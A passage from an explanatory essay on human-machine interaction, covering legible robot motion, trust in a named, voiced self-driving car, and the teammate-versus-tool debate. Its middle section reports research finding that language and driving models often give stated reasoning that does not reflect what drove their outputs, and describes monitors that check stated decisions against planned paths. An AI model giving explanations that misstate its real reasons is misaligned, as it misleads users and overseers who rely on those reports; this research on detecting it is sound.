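The formula fails in the last row because it allows for only two goals. A real observer who saw the hand swing 40 centimetres out might think the robot had a different goal or was broken. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far the motion can depart from what people expect. In the paper's studies with novice users, exaggeration within the limit made the robot's intent easier to read. Beyond it, the motion became confusing and people's confidence fell.

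Legible motion suits a robot arm working beside a person because it needs no screen or speech. It can show which of several bottles the robot will pick up, but not why. It also depends on people interpreting the robot's movements as they would a person's, which works only if engineers have planned the motion to match what people expect.

### A name and a voice

A humanlike manner can change how people react to a machine without changing what the machine can do. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested this with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features. The last group had the same car, but it was called Iris, was described as female and gave a similar explanation in a recorded human voice.

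After about six minutes on a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers had designed the crash to be almost impossible to avoid. They measured trust with a questionnaire before the crash, and by participants' heart rates and how startled they looked on video when it happened.

On the combined measure, people trusted Iris more than the same car without a name or voice (a difference of 0.48 standard deviations). They also rated it as more capable of thinking and sensing, and blamed it less for the crash. But the gap in trust came mainly from the physical reactions, and the two self-driving groups did not differ significantly on the questionnaire alone.

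Calm during a crash is an uncertain sign of trust. A friendly voice might relax people without persuading them that the car drives well, and the two physical measures were only weakly correlated (0.28). The crash was also clearly the other driver's fault, so the experiment cannot show how people would judge a humanlike car that had caused one. Waytz and colleagues expected people to give a humanlike car more credit if it had avoided the crash.

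A designer who wants trust to match reliability would see any increase in trust as a warning, because Iris was no more reliable than the car without a name. Waytz and colleagues see a benefit in persuading people to use good technology. That is reasonable if the car is safer than its driver and needs no supervision. If the driver has to watch the road, the same voice could lead them to stop watching. Participants in every group showed almost no distraction, but each driving course lasted only about six minutes.

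### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

When a machine explains its choice in ordinary language, the reasons it gives may not match what drove the choice. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. In one common test, they add a hint to a question and, when the hint influences the model's answer, check whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to reason step by step mentioned relying on such hints less than 20 percent of the time.

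How faithfully models explain their decisions varies with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, although the study tested only hints that invited the model to agree with someone. Users therefore cannot assume that an explanation is true or that it is invented.

#### Cars that explain their driving

Some experimental driving systems take in camera images, write a sentence or more of reasoning and then produce a path for the car. A passenger who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" would naturally assume that the car is slowing because of the pedestrian. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested such assumptions in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by changing the written reasoning in four of these systems while keeping the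 images the same.

Researchers changed the wording, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. Any change of wording might shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They then compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to changes in the meaning of its written reasoning, but rewriting the decision moved the path only 19 percent as much as blanking the cameras. In two other systems, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler had a larger effect than changing its meaning, so the text seemed to matter mainly because it was present.

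The researchers also checked whether each car's planned path matched the direction given in its own unedited reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5's path went to the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's did so in 66 of 74 scenes from the same collection of recorded drives, and in 187 of 202 from another. The test judged direction by where the path ended, so a small move to the left on a road bending right could count as a contradiction. That may explain some of Alpamayo's poor result, though the test was the same for AutoVLA.

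AutoVLA's results show that a statement can describe an action without causing it. Its text would help a passenger who wants to know which way the car is about to go, but it would be much less useful to a supervisor who hoped to correct the car by editing its reasoning, because changing the words hardly changed the path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) similarly concludes that language reasoning in current driving models runs alongside path planning instead of feeding into it.

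Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the images. For example, when they erased a truck that the reasoning had mentioned, the new reasoning no longer mentioned it. This is encouraging because it shows that the text responds to the scene, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre that the new text described.

#### Making words and actions agree

Driving models can improve at driving without getting better at explaining their actions. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an evaluation of Alpamayo models in which further training often improved the path while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the models that predicted paths most accurately were among the most likely to give justifications that did not fit their actions. Training for faithfulness made the justifications more consistent with the actions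 but reduced path accuracy by about 5 percent. A company that rewards its engineers only for driving performance would have no reason to accept that loss.

A monitor can also check whether the stated decision matches the planned path while the car is driving. If the text reads "stopping" but the path continues through the junction, the monitor can flag the conflict or reject the plan. *Commit2Drive* (2026) goes further by requiring the path planner to follow the stated decision.

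An explanation can match a car's motion and still give the wrong reason for it. A car that slows for the vehicle ahead could correctly say that it is slowing but wrongly give a pedestrian as the reason. The passenger would conclude that the car reacts to pedestrians, when it may not have detected this one. An interface should therefore mark what the car has detected and show its planned path beside the explanation, so that people can check at least part of it.

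### Teammate or tool

As machines start to converse and pursue goals, researchers disagree about whether to design them as teammates or as tools. The teammate view goes back at least to *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002), which argued that users should be able to see what a machine is doing and redirect it easily. Klein and colleagues added the idea of a Basic Compact, the usually unspoken agreement among people working together to pursue shared goals and repair misunderstandings. They expected future agents to be, at best, team members in the way a young child or a novice can be, and did not claim that machines could already keep such an agreement.

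Bradshaw and colleagues later made the most practical argument for this view. In shared, fast-changing work, a colleague who can do every task alone but cannot coordinate with anyone is a serious nuisance. Making a machine more capable does not solve this problem, and may make it worse if the machine acts faster than the others can follow.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, says that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He thinks that treating them as partners obscures who is responsible for the result, and he names the coactive design work of Johnson and colleagues as an example of what he considers a mistake. He wants people to feel that they are operating the machine, however much it does.

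Shneiderman argues that more automation need not mean less human control, although Sheridan and Verplank's scale implies that it does. A surgical robot automates a great deal and gives the surgeon finer control of an incision. An airbag is highly automatic and leaves no time for human control. Playing the piano is at the other extreme, because the point is for the person to do it. His example of excessive automation is a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX that the manual did not describe and pilots were not trained to override.

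The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Both would have wanted the 737 MAX's pilots to know about the system and be able to stop it. They disagree about how a machine may resist its user. Klein and colleagues want machines that can negotiate goals, which implies that a machine may object. Shneiderman also accepts machines that refuse, such as an engine that will not reverse its thrust until sensors show that the aircraft is on the ground. But that refusal follows a fixed rule, which pilots can learn and an authority can approve, whereas a machine that negotiates may refuse for reasons that are new to its user.

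Fixed rules are easier to predict and test than negotiation, and they make it easier to assign responsibility, so they suit dangers that designers can list in advance. Negotiation is more useful for tasks such as planning a project, where nobody can list every conflict beforehand. The machine does not need a name or a personality in either case.

#### The trouble with "the loop"

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to another comforting phrase, "human in the loop", and compares its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. A robot's control loop sends commands back to its motors, but many decision systems have no such return path. An official who reads a computer's recommendation may be "in the loop" only in the everyday sense of being kept informed.

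The label can also have legal consequences. Wilson and colleagues note that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions made "solely" by automated means. An organisation that adds a person with little influence over its decisions may therefore leave the people affected with less protection than if it had added nobody.

Wilson and colleagues criticise the tool view as well. Shneiderman has suggested reversing the phrase "human in the loop" to put computers in the loop and people at the centre. They reply that this keeps the misleading image of a loop and hides the many ways people and machines can combine. They also note that the word "collaboration" risks making machines sound human.

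Their criticism does not show that human involvement is useless. A program that cannot send an email until someone approves it has a real point of control, whatever its makers call it. But approval may achieve little, as when Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence supports the claim. Those questions are just as useful when a system is called a "teammate" or a "tool" as when a person is said to be "in the loop."

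### A machine that never fails

At the end of his essay, Norman considered equipment that never failed and could handle every possible situation. It would need no operator, and therefore no feedback or interaction with one. He argued for feedback because real equipment does fail.

Nobody could easily tell that a machine had reached this point. A machine that has completed 1,000 varied tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3 percent, because a machine with that rate would have a 5 percent chance of such a record. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tasks without a failure, all typical of the machine's future work. Its owners would want feedback at least until it had completed them.

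Even if they could be certain, Norman's conclusion would hold for an operator, whose job is to deal with what the machine cannot do, but not for the person the machine is working for. A passenger might ask a flawless car to take her to the airport and learn on the way that her flight is cancelled. The car is still doing what she asked, but she no longer wants it. She needs a way to tell the car, and to choose an alternative she needs to know where she is and how long each one would take.

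A more capable car might learn of the cancellation first and predict that she would rather go home. Sometimes that would be enough, but the prediction has to come from evidence about her, such as her past choices, which is guidance she has given in another form. If she has not yet decided between going home and taking the train, she has no settled preference for the car to predict.

People's goals also conflict. A passenger may want the car to wait outside the terminal while an ambulance needs the space. Driving skill, however perfect, does not determine whose need comes first. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that only people are held responsible for consequences and decide how much authority to delegate. Someone has to make the rule about ambulances and check afterwards whether it works as intended.
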